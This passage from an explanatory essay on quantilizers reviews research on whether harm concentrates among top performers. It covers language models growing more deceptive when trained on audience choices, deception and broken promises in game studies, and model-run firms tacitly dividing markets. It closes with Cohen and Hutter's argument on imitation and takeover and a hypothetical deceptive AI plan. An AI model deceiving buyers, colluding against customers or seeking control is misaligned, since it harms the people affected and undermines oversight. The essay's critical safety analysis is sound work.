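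| Speech with populist language | 26.69% | 30.01%, 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45%, 24.97% |
| Post with numbers not in the article | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% |
| Post that encourages unsafe or illegal acts | 1.60% | 1.69%, 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24%, 1.37% |

Most of the rates rose, but the relative increases make the changes look much larger than they were. The most striking figure in the abstract, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three extra posts in a hundred. A 16.3% increase in promoting harmful behavior amounts to roughly three posts in the whole test. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by 14.7% or 28.9%, depending on the training.

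The abstract also pairs some figures from different runs. It lists a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Llama's sales rose 6.3% with plain training, which raised deception by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from text feedback, which raised sales by 5.9%.

Some of the checks don't measure harm in the sense used here. "Take back our country," for example, is populist language but doesn't deceive or coerce anyone. The disinformation check flags numbers that aren't in the source, so it would flag a true statistic from the model's training data and miss a false claim without a number.

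### How far choosing between two messages can go

If a share *p* of a model's messages break a rule, then the chance that at least one of two messages breaks it is

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p².

However the audience chooses between two messages, its choice can at most double the rate of rule-breaking. This limit, which matches the cost bound with *q* = 0.5, makes the experiment a fairly mild form of selection.

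We can also work out how much the audience would have to like the rule-breaking messages to produce a given change. Suppose that when only one of the two messages breaks the rule, the audience picks that one with probability *w*. The new rate is then

p² + 2p(1 − p) × w.

Invented numbers in Llama's campaign speeches rose from 5.08% to 6.41%, which would require a *w* of about 64%. In its social media posts they fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, which would require a *w* of about 34%, so this audience would have preferred the posts without invented numbers about two times in three. For Qwen's social media posts, the formula gives a *w* of more than 100% with either kind of training, so selection alone can't explain those two results.

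Noise is one possible explanation. Qwen's figures correspond to about 17 posts out of 1,024 before training and 41 or 49 afterward. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance, but it is much less certain that the rate more than doubled. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, and the untrained Qwen model's rate was 2.70% instead of 1.66%. The untrained model hasn't learned from either audience, so this difference is probably chance. If its true rate is 1.66%, selection can raise it to 3.3% at most, but if it is 2.70%, the limit is 5.3%, and both trained models are below that.

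El and Zou report much smaller margins of error, but these come from running GPT-4o's check three times. They mainly measure how consistently GPT-4o grades, not how much the results would change if the model wrote new posts.

A trained model could also actually exceed the limit. The limit applies to the messages the audience selected, but a trained model, like Carey's pinball players, learns from the selected examples and doesn't simply draw from them. Training changes how it writes about everything. If posts with precise figures are popular, the model may learn to include such figures and then invent them when an article has none. In an example from El and Zou, an article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the model trained with text feedback writes that 80 people died. Text feedback also teaches the model what the audience says about the messages, and the effect of that isn't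 limited to a factor of two.

### Did misbehavior bring the success?

El and Zou call their result a bargain, in which models succeed by behaving worse. To check that the success was real, they showed pairs of Llama's sales pitches to 38 people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). If training had made no difference, the expected share would be 50%. The evidence is a little weaker than the reported p-value suggests, because the test treats each person's choices as independent.

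Very little of this advantage can have come from the deception that GPT-4o detected, because only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches failed the check. If buyers had chosen every one of those pitches and otherwise been indifferent, the trained model would have won only 51.3% of the choices. By the same calculation, the misbehavior detected in Qwen's social media posts could explain at most 2.4 of its 7.5 percentage points of extra success. So unless GPT-4o missed a great deal, most of the improvement came from something else, such as livelier writing, and the misbehavior looks more like a side effect of training.

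The results also depend on the audience. The second audience consisted of short demographic profiles, such as a low-income 27-year-old man in a city, instead of biographies. The models' success increased at least as much on average with this audience as with the first. Deceptive sales pitches and populist language again became more common, but the rate of invented numbers in campaign speeches didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%.

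Both audiences saw only the finished messages, not the product description or news article behind them. A simulated customer couldn't find out that a smartwatch case wasn't really silicone, return it or leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might penalize invented claims, which could reduce the misbehavior or reverse it.

The experiment also can't show that competition caused any of this. *Moloch's Bargain* has no control condition without competition, whereas every design in Huber and colleagues' study of human competition had one. The instructions don't mention a rival, and during training each draft competes only with another draft from the same model. A company with no competitors would train its model the same way if it tested two versions of an advertisement. A suitable control would have the audience judge one message at a time and reward the model for each person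 who says they would buy. Another would train the model on a randomly chosen draft from each pair, to show how much misbehavior comes from the extra training.

### Changing the payoffs themselves

*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* comes much closer to testing payoff structure. This 2026 paper calculates how much a player could gain through deception in randomly generated games, without using people or language models. In the zero-sum games, a computer drew each of one player's payoffs at random between −1 and 1, and the other player's payoff was the negative of that. In the general-sum games, it drew both players' payoffs independently.

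The average gain from deception was substantially larger in the zero-sum games than in the others, where it was consistently low. In zero-sum games, the gain also grew with the number of actions. With more actions, a player who can steer a predictable opponent is more likely to have a very good reply to whatever the opponent does. In a random game, the best reply to a known move earns 0.33 on average with two actions and 0.82 with ten.

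The general-sum games also contain good replies, so this alone doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that honest play already does fairly well in those games. Two friends who want to meet for dinner but slightly disagree about where gain most by telling each other where they will be. A goalkeeper and a penalty taker gain nothing by telling each other the truth, because each benefits if the other guesses wrong.

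This is the most direct support so far for the idea that the highest payoffs involve more deception in zero-sum settings, but it concerns what a skilled player could gain, not what people do. Such feints are also legitimate in many games, like a bluff in poker, and wouldn't count as harm there. Random general-sum games also differ from positive-sum ones. The players' interests are unrelated on average in random games but largely coincide in a good business partnership, where there might be even less to gain from deception. The possible gain also varies widely around the average. The paper proves that it can be zero in some games and arbitrarily large in others.

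### Separating the game from the player

A zero-sum game may offer more chances to gain from a lie, but an agent won't necessarily take them. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) measures separately how often such chances arise and how often language models take them. A model announces what it will do, for example how many fish it will catch from a shared lake, and then acts. Before any model plays, a program goes through every possible set of announcements and counts the cases in which a player would gain by breaking a promise. Researchers can then measure how often a model breaks its promise in those cases.

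Suppose a player can gain by breaking a promise in 40% of situations in one game and 10% in another. A model that takes half of these chances in the first game and all of them in the second will break promises for gain in 20% of situations in the first and 10% in the second. The first game has more harm, even though the model behaved better in it. Few studies that compare people across fields can separate how often people could gain by cheating from how often they took the chance, because nobody can list every opportunity a cyclist or a founder had to cheat.

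*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 standard games. The models behaved similarly when they had to compete or coordinate, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's models went from cooperating about half the time to almost never over four generations, while Google's went from 8.3% to 56.8%. Because models differ this much under identical payoffs, a result from one or two of them is weak evidence about payoff structure in general, or about people.

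Models may also act as rivals when they have no incentive to. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), each agent needed information that others held, and agents lost nothing by sending it. Most models still fell well short of perfect cooperation, even with step-by-step instructions for requesting and sharing. They may have learned to try to beat others rather than simply do well. When the researchers added a reward for sharing, models answered more requests. Withholding information isn't necessarily harmful, but this result shows that changing the reward can change behavior while the tasks stay the same.

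More deception doesn't always bring more success, either. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had language models bid against each other for work. The models used deception in most of their bids even when the instructions didn't mention it. Telling them that deception was allowed made them use more of it in each bid but didn't help them win. In longer negotiations, the stronger models won 80% of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when they permitted it. These models hadn't yet learned from earlier rounds of bidding, and models that learn which lies work might do better.

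### Businesses run by competing agents

Simulated markets add a third party, the customer, who can lose when sellers cooperate. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models ran rival firms, each trying to maximize its own profit. In some, the models divided the market or restricted output without agreeing to do so, and only strict enforcement of rules prevented this. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), by contrast, sellers undercut each other until they were selling below cost.

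Firms competing for profit produced both outcomes. As in the earlier cartel example, the outcome that was worse for sellers was better for buyers, at least in the short run. Most experiments in the review involve only two firms with fixed rules for interacting, so it is unclear which outcome would occur in a larger market.

*CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates a richer economy, in which six agents run two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers, and bargain with each other for 90 simulated days. A farmer and a roaster can both gain from a trade, while the two farmers compete for the same roasters, so each agent faces positive-sum and zero-sum payoffs at once. In a related simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, several vending-machine businesses compete for the same customers and have less to gain from each other.

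Each firm in *CoffeeBench* takes hundreds or thousands of actions in a run, which is enough to compare how it treats its trading partners with how it treats its direct rival. Researchers could run the economy many times, rank the firms by income, and count the false claims and broken agreements of the top earners. They could then add a bonus for out-earning the rival firm, as Becks and Milinski did with their students, and repeat the count.

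## Which payoff structure a quantilizer's tasks resemble

Many real tasks mix zero-sum and positive-sum payoffs, as the simulated coffee trade does. MIRI introduced quantilizers with two examples. The stock-market agent described earlier is closer to zero-sum, since a trader who beats the market does so at other investors' expense. The other agent tries to cure cancer, a task closer to positive-sum because a cure would help almost everyone.

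The positive-sum goal can go wrong too. An agent that only wants less cancer might spread another fatal disease, because people who die of it young can't get cancer later. Cancer researchers don't do this, so a quantilizer that learned from them would be unlikely to do it either. Traders rarely cause crashes, but some trade on inside information or spread false rumors, and a quantilizer gives much less protection against harmful things that people actually do.

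### How the goal changes the ranking

The payoff structure depends on the utility function as well as the field. Suppose a company gives an agent the records of 1,000 people who develop and sell drugs. If the goal is to design a drug that binds tightly to a particular protein, the best chemists rank highest, even if their drugs earn nothing because the disease is so rare. If the goal is to earn the most from drugs, the top slice will include people who were good at marketing or keeping competitors out. The people behind OxyContin would rank very high on earnings, although its active ingredient was decades old.

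The harm level is the same under both goals because the agent starts from the same records. Only the concentration ratio differs. So a designer can make a quantilizer safer by choosing a different score, even if they can't change how people behave in the field.

### Four questions about a task

Using a relative score, such as a rank or a return above the market average, instead of an absolute one can raise the harm level because it gives people a reason to hurt their rivals. It doesn't necessarily change the concentration ratio, because ranking the same results doesn't change their order.

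The harm level is likely to be higher where people can raise their own score by hurting rivals. Chess scores are purely relative, but they lead to little harm because players can do little to each other at the board. The ratio depends on who does the harm. It stays near 1 if everyone does the same amount, and falls below 1 if the weaker contestants do most of it, as with the students who undercounted envelopes.

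A score may leave out costs that outsiders bear. A factory's profit, for example, doesn't include the cost of a dirty river to people downstream, so ranking factories by profit doesn't count pollution against them. If dumping waste saves a lot of money, it will be more common among the most profitable factories than among factories overall. If it makes no difference to profit, it will be about equally common in both groups, and the ratio will be about 1.

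It matters whether people can use harmful methods with little chance of getting caught. Enforcement lowers the harm level by deterring people, and it lowers the ratio by taking away the gains of those it catches. The risk from a quantilizer with a small *q* is greatest when a harmful method works very well but few people use it.

### Drug design, share trading and sales copy

The table applies these questions to three tasks. The last two rows are rough judgments, not measurements.

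| | Design a drug that binds a target | Beat the stock market | Write the ad that sells most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative or absolute score? | Absolute | Relative | Absolute, though some sales come from rivals |
| Can people gain by lowering others' scores? | No | Yes, by misleading other traders | Sometimes, by making false claims about rivals |
| What does the score leave out? | Side effects | Damage to the wider economy | Disappointed buyers |
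| Harmful methods that people rarely detect? | Few, if someone repeats the test | Inside information, false rumors | Exaggeration |
| Harm level | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Concentration ratio | Near 1, unless tight binders are more toxic | Possibly very high | Depends on when the seller measures success |

In drug design, the main risk is that the score accidentally rewards something harmful. If the molecules that bind most tightly also tend to bind to unintended proteins, the top slice will be more toxic than average. Fraud could also matter if the agent learns from published results. If 1% of papers contained invented data and all of these reported exceptionally tight binding, they could make up half of the top 2%. Repeating the measurements would expose the fraud before anyone took the drug, so most of the damage would be wasted time.

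Share trading is more worrying. Investors together own the whole market, so before fees, some can earn more than the average return only if others earn less. Honest traders find it hard to beat the market reliably, so their expected returns are close together, and traders with even a modest illegal advantage can fill the top slice.

Suppose honest traders' expected returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and 1% of traders use inside information that adds 5 points. Ranked by expected return, insiders make up about 95% of the top 1% of traders, a concentration ratio of about 95. But luck may move a trader's actual return in a single year by 20 points or so. If we rank the same traders by what they earned that year, insiders make up only about 2% of the top 1%. A researcher who studied the year's most successful traders could easily conclude that inside information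 was a minor problem, while a quantilizer with good forecasts would choose insider trading nearly every time.

Suppose an honest ad sells 100 units and buyers return 5, while an exaggerated ad sells 115 and buyers return 25. The exaggerated ad ranks higher by initial sales, but the honest ad ranks higher after returns, by 95 to 90. The same set of ads could therefore have a ratio above 1 when scored by initial sales and below 1 when scored by sales after returns. Buyers in El and Zou's simulated markets couldn't return anything, yet training on their choices made deceptive pitches only slightly more common.

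### What people ask AI systems to do

Most current use of AI doesn't look like a contest. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified about a million messages from people with personal accounts. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. About two thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change the user's own text. Someone who wants a clearer letter or a workout plan usually has no rival to hurt.

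Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes similar figures in its Economic Index. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) reported that 35% of conversations in its chat product involved computer and mathematical work, mostly coding. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced, most commonly explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). The score for tasks like these is usually absolute. For example, whether a program works doesn't depend on what other programmers do.

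Use of Claude for more competitive tasks is growing, though. The March edition highlighted two kinds of work that developers had automated by connecting Claude to their own software: finding and writing to potential customers, and monitoring markets and proposing investments. Each had at least doubled its share of this traffic in three months. They closely match two of the three tasks in the table, the two with less reassuring answers.

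AI may also create harmful tasks that hardly existed before. The economist Daron Acemoglu has argued that some tasks made possible by AI have negative social value, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. If a task consists of manipulating people, every action in the top slice does harm, and raising *q* would help only by making the agent worse at manipulation.

### Why usage figures don't settle the question

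Most of these figures describe chat, in which a person reads each answer and decides what to do with it. An autonomous quantilizer would choose actions itself. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is OpenAI's study of Codex, its own agent for coding and other office work. It found that people mostly use Codex to get work done rather than to ask for advice.

How common this kind of delegation appears depends on what researchers count. Fewer than 1% of people active on personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but it produced 16.5% of the text that OpenAI's systems generated for those accounts. Among business accounts, 17.3% of active people had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the text. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated set of usage figures, excludes Codex and business accounts, and OpenAI warns that it probably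 underrepresents business and technical uses.

People also supervise agents less closely. In Anthropic's June figures, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while a typical session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took a single instruction. A writer who sees every draft can remove a false claim before publication, but someone who gives one instruction may notice it only afterward, if at all.

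The categories don't show the payoff structure either. A "document" could be meeting notes or a misleading prospectus for investors. Rare tasks can also do most of the harm. If one task in a hundred does $500 of harm and the others do $1 each, that task accounts for more than 80% of the total.

Companies might use quantilizers for competitive tasks more often than they use chatbots for them, because a quantilizer needs a score that can rank thousands of possible actions. Profit, sales and win rates are easy to measure, but the quality of an explanation is much harder to score. Nobody has enough experience with real quantilizers to know whether companies would use them this way.

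### When the goal is to make money

For an open-ended goal such as "make money", the base distribution would include everything people do for money, from baking bread to running a hedge fund. Even if harm isn't concentrated among the top earners within any single field, it can be heavily concentrated among the top earners overall.

Suppose 90 bakers do 1 unit of harm each and 10 traders do 10 units each, and every trader earns more than every baker. Within each field everyone does the same harm, so the concentration ratio is 1. Across all 100 people the average harm is 1.9 units, but the best-paid tenth are all traders, so a 0.1-quantilizer would do 10 units of harm, for a ratio of about 5.3. Pooling the fields could also make the agent safer, if the best-paid field were the least harmful. The effect of pooling therefore depends heavily on how well harmful work pays compared with useful work.

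Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015), in *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, gathered rough estimates of how much each profession in the United States helped or hurt people outside it in 2005. We can divide these estimates by what each profession earned.

| Profession | Effect on others per dollar earned | Income at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | −$0.33 | $2,075,000 |
| Law | −$0.10 | $1,627,000 |
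| Management | $0, or −$0.60 | $1,273,000 |
| Engineering | +$0.15 | $452,000 |
| Research | +$9.28 | $399,000 |
| Teaching | +$2.28 | $126,000 |

The second figure for management comes from research suggesting that many executives get raises at their shareholders' expense. The effect of sales would be useful to know, but Lockwood and colleagues found no overall estimate and set it to zero.

On these figures, the professions that help others most have much lower top incomes than finance and law. People in finance and law were 1.3% of workers but 22.3% of the top 1% of earners. Engineers, researchers and teachers together were 6.3% of workers and 7.2% of the top 1%.

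We can use this to estimate a concentration ratio for an agent that ranks people by income. Finance and law cost others about 1.6% of national income. Among the top 1%, people in these fields cost others an average of 24 cents per dollar they earn. Since the top 1% earn about a fifth of all income, their share of the cost is roughly 1.1% of national income, or two thirds of the total. Dividing that share by *q* = 0.01 gives a ratio of about 67.

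Most of this number comes from Lockwood and colleagues' assumption that every dollar earned in a profession has the same effect. Under that assumption, a banker who earns 20 times as much does 20 times the harm. Per dollar of income, the harm is only about three times as high among the top 1% as overall. We can't tell from the data whether the richest bankers behave worse than junior ones.

The estimates for the professions are also weak, as Lockwood and colleagues stress. The figure for finance is the extra that investors pay for funds that try to beat the market. They pay these fees voluntarily, and an honest trader's gain isn't harm in the sense used here, so the figure is closer to a measure of waste than of harm. The figures for law and engineering come from a single comparison of countries, and the one for research rests on the value people place on the longer lives that medical research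 has made possible.

The 80,000 Hours careers-advice article *Which professions are paid too much given their value to society?* points out that these are average effects, and that finance could be good on average but harmful if it grows. The effect of one more trader matters more here, because a trading agent would join the traders already in a market.

An agent told to make money could also find methods far worse than an average job in finance. If payoffs from fraud have a heavier tail than payoffs from honest business, a quantilizer with a small enough *q* would select mostly fraud, however rare fraud is. It seems sensible to treat "make money" as a dangerous goal for a quantilizer, even though most ways of making money are harmless.

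### What safer designs give up

A designer can replace the broad goal with narrower ones. For example, a company could have an agent design molecules and leave pricing and marketing to people, instead of telling it to earn as much as possible from drugs. This keeps marketing tricks out of the top slice, but the company loses any good plan that combines chemistry with marketing, and its staff do more of the work. According to MIRI, Taylor also proposed limiting the agent's impact only within a chosen domain, so that it could still have large effects elsewhere. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post about building quantilizers from language models, questions this idea because it seems to lead to the same procedure as before.

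Another remedy is to screen the people the agent learns from. In the earlier example, 5% of demonstrations used a harmful method that added one standard deviation to a normally distributed payoff, and these made up about 36% of the top hundredth. If screening removes four fifths of the harmful cases at random, the rest make up about 9%. The concentration ratio rises slightly, from about 7 to about 9, even though the agent is only about a quarter as likely to use the harmful method.

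But screening probably won't be random. The most successful cheats may be the ones who best avoid detection, and they would stay in the data, near the top. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting a language model to describe what "a good person" would do, but notes that the model might imitate someone who only thinks they are good. Specifying that the person is also extremely capable makes the output more useful and a bad outcome more likely.

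Raising *q* is the simplest remedy, and the payoff lost depends on how unequal payoffs are. If payoffs follow a bell curve, the top hundredth average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean and the top tenth about 1.8. Moving from *q* = 0.01 to *q* = 0.1 gives up about a third of the advantage over an average person and makes the worst-case harm ten times smaller. It also takes less computing time, because the agent generates about 10 candidates, rather than 100, for each one it keeps.

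With a Pareto tail of α = 1.1, the same change gives up about 88% of the average payoff, and it doesn't make harm less frequent if the harmful method doubles a person's payoff. Raising *q* therefore loses little payoff on tasks in which people get similar results, but a great deal when the task is making money, where the designer would most like to raise *q*.

The post expresses doubt that quantilizing is worth the trouble. A quantilizer that is much more useful than the model it draws from is also more dangerous, and a larger model might be a better use of the same computing power. A commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than plain imitation. The commenter thinks the larger problem is that the behavior the agent learns from may not be safe, and no choice of *q* can fix that.

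### How bad imitated harm could get

The most successful people may do a lot of harm, but Cohen and Hutter observe in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human. They conclude that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause extinction.

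Some researchers think a very good imitator might develop a part that pursues goals of its own. To predict people well, the system has to decide what to think about, and the part that decides this might seek power to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's choices have only ever affected computation inside the system. The simplest theory it could learn about its own actions would therefore leave out any effect on the outside world, so it would have no reason to try to take over.

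Their argument is about imitation, but the cost bound extends a weaker form of it to quantilizers. About 100 billion people have lived, and none has gained total control. If everyone had the same chance of doing so, that chance is unlikely to exceed about 3 in 100 billion. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that chose a whole human life at once could raise that chance to at most 3 in a billion.

That calculation is too optimistic, because most of those people lived without computers or modern weapons. Some people have also tried to conquer much of the world and failed. An agent that followed their plans with better information, or with a million copies of itself working together, might succeed. An agent that makes many separate choices can also combine ordinary human actions into a sequence that no person would carry out.

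The limit is also very high. People who never came close to total control have started wars that killed tens of millions. Human precedent makes extinction less likely, but it still allows nearly every kind of harm in the evidence about top performers, including fraud that ruins investors and drugs that kill patients.

It also protects only against actions that the agent is actually no more than 1/*q* times as likely to take as a human. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that as *q* shrinks, a language model becomes more likely to produce something no human would, such as the plan of a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant biologist. If such plans score well, the quantilizer will select them, and past human behavior puts no bound on the harm they could do.
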